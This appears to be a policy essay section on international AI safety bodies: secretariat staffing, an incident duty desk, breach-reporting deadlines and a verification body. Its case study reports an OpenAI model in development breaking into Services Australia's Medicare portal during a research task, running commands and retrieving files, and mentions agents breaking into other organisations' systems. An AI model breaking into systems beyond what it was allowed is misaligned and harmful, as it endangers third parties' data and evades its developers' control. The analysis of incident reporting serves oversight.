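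A ceiling on staff is simple to check, but members can evade it by moving work to contractors or to the largest member's own officials, who don't count. The telecoms office in Riga relied on external staff from the start. A ceiling can also rule out useful tasks. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.5 people working 37.5 hours each, and between five and six people after allowing for holidays and illness. Under a ceiling of ten, an incident desk would use more than half the office. Members could avoid this by sharing the watch, with institutes in Asia and Australia, then Europe and Kenya, then North America each covering eight hours. They would then have to trust one another with the night's reports and hand over carefully at every change of shift.

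Borrowed staff cost the office little and return to their own institutes afterwards. If an office of ten borrowed everyone for two years, five new people would arrive each year. If each needed four months to learn the job, the office would lose 20 of its 120 working months a year, a sixth of its capacity, and some knowledge would leave with every departure. A small institute might also have nobody to lend. Adan and colleagues suggested joint funding to help poorer members take part in working groups, and the same fund could pay for them to lend staff. Without it, the office would come to depend on its richest member.

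A narrow mandate limits a secretariat's work directly, while the other tools do so only indirectly, but new problems fall outside it. The Network's first guidance leaves out AI agents, so an office that could work only on that guidance would have had no role when agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Members could widen the mandate, but if they decide by consensus, the member whose company had caused the problem could block the change.

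Outside review takes money and staff time, and a ten-person office has little of either to spare. Reviewers are also hard to find, because most people who understand AI testing work for the institutes, the developers, or firms that hope to sell to them. Auditors from another field could at least check whether the staff had grown faster than the work. One review shortly before each renewal would probably be enough, and would give members evidence for their vote. A narrow mandate with such a review seems better than a low ceiling or an office of borrowed staff, especially if the office will handle incidents, where experience matters most.

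### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

An incident desk might have helped Australia in September 2026. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI model still under development was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

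Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of earlier runs that it began after the Hugging Face break-in. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed an address where the public can report security problems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day, and it tended to attract hoaxes. They found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and had confirmed the fault by 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email.

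| Step | Time taken | What could have shortened it | Does it depend on the company's legal duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers what its model did | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of its own models | Yes, if the law requires monitoring |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | At least 29 days more | A legal deadline | Yes |
| Somebody reads the email | A day and a half | A staffed contact point | No |
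| Services Australia confirms the fault | About four days | Technical help | No |
| The institute and the prime minister's office hear | About four days | An agreed list of people to call | No |

More than 80 of the roughly 92 days passed before anyone in Australia could have acted. OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was voluntary for now, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

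Through bilateral contacts, OpenAI could have told the US centre, which already had a testing agreement with the company, and the centre could have phoned Canberra. But OpenAI had no duty to tell the centre about a break-in abroad, and the centre had no duty to pass the news on. American officials would also have been reporting an American company to a foreign government that might prosecute it. Personal contact between leaders did not help either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in early September, about a week before the email. By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks.

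A network with a duty desk would have given the company a better place to report the weakness. The person on duty would have had the numbers of Australia's institute and its cyber security centre, and could have reached both within hours. The home affairs minister estimates that attackers now exploit a newly found weakness within about ten hours, and the report of this one sat unread in an inbox for more than three times as long. The desk could also have asked the other nine members to check their own systems. OpenAI's first email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys), but the company's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The desk could have questioned the first account and asked for the logs, but it could not have compelled OpenAI to provide them or acted before the company called.

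If a treaty agency had instead required members to make companies report breaches within three days of discovering them, OpenAI would have had to report by about 15 August, still almost two months after the breach. The agency could have told Australia the same day if its rules allowed a warning without the approval of the company's home government.

If a desk had cut the last nine days to one, and a legal deadline had cut the 29 days to three, the deadline would have saved roughly 26 days and the desk roughly eight.

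| Arrangement | Days from breach to Australia's institute |
|---|---|
| What happened | 54 + 29 + 9 = 92 |
| Duty desk, no legal duty | 54 + 29 + 1 = 84 |
| Legal duty, no desk | 54 + 3 + 9 = 66 |
| Both | 54 + 3 + 1 = 58 |

The legal duty saves 26 days and the desk saves eight. Only closer monitoring inside the company could have shortened the first 54 days.

A reporting deadline also works only if the rules cover the incident and the company complies. California requires developers to report some incidents, but state officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so a high threshold might have excluded it too. Services Australia's record suggests that a reporting duty can achieve little by itself.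 Auditors found that the agency reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

Australia doesn't need an international agency to make AI companies report security incidents by a deadline, because it has customers they don't want to lose. In November the government announced plans for a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The reporting period is undecided, and companies that report in time may get some protection from penalties. The law is due in parliament in 2027 and would cover every developer of advanced models that wants to operate in the country. A smaller country may have less leverage, and would gain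 more from an international desk or agency that passed on what companies had told the authorities in Brussels or Canberra.

### A network for testing and a formal body for verification

iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* describes an Australian plan in which the AI Safety Institute would assess models and provide expertise, and a regulator would impose penalties. Governments could divide the work the same way internationally, with the Network developing tests and a formal body checking that companies and states keep their promises.

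*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that national institutes first test models under national rules. They would then work together through the Network, building on agreements such as the one between Britain and the United States, and set up secure ways to exchange results. An agency like the IAEA would come later. The paper compares the institutes' evaluations to the IAEA's safeguards, which overstates what the institutes can do, since most of them test only what companies choose to show them. But the order is sensible, because inspectors need methods that give different teams the same result, and the Network's first joint test found that three competent institutes could score the same model differently.

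Membership could also differ between the two bodies. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, rated three possible groups for writing AI standards. The countries behind the Seoul declaration scored high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, while a worldwide group scored high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise. A group that included both the United States and China scored high on expertise and in the middle on speed and legitimacy, and Fort thought it best suited to subjects such as incident response plans. On this reasoning, the Network could stay small and quick, while a body that verified commitments would need China and most other countries to accept its findings.

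Combining them creates a problem that neither has alone. Companies let the British institute test unreleased models partly because it can't fine them. If its results went straight to an inspectorate, developers might show it less. Members could let the Network share its methods but not its results with the formal body, which would run its own tests. That protects trust but means testing some models twice. Members could also require the Network to hand over evidence only of serious incidents, which protects the public better but gives companies a reason to be careful about what evaluators see.

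A formal body might have to begin without the United States. The EU can already demand information from developers, and Australia intends to. Those two members could agree to exchange incident reports and set up a small joint office to warn other countries, including those outside the Network. American companies would have to report to it indirectly, as a condition of selling in both markets. The office could check whether companies had reported on time and whether their test environments met the containment standards the scientists want, if the two governments wrote those standards into law. It could not inspect a laboratory in California, so it could verify a limit on training only with the US government's consent.
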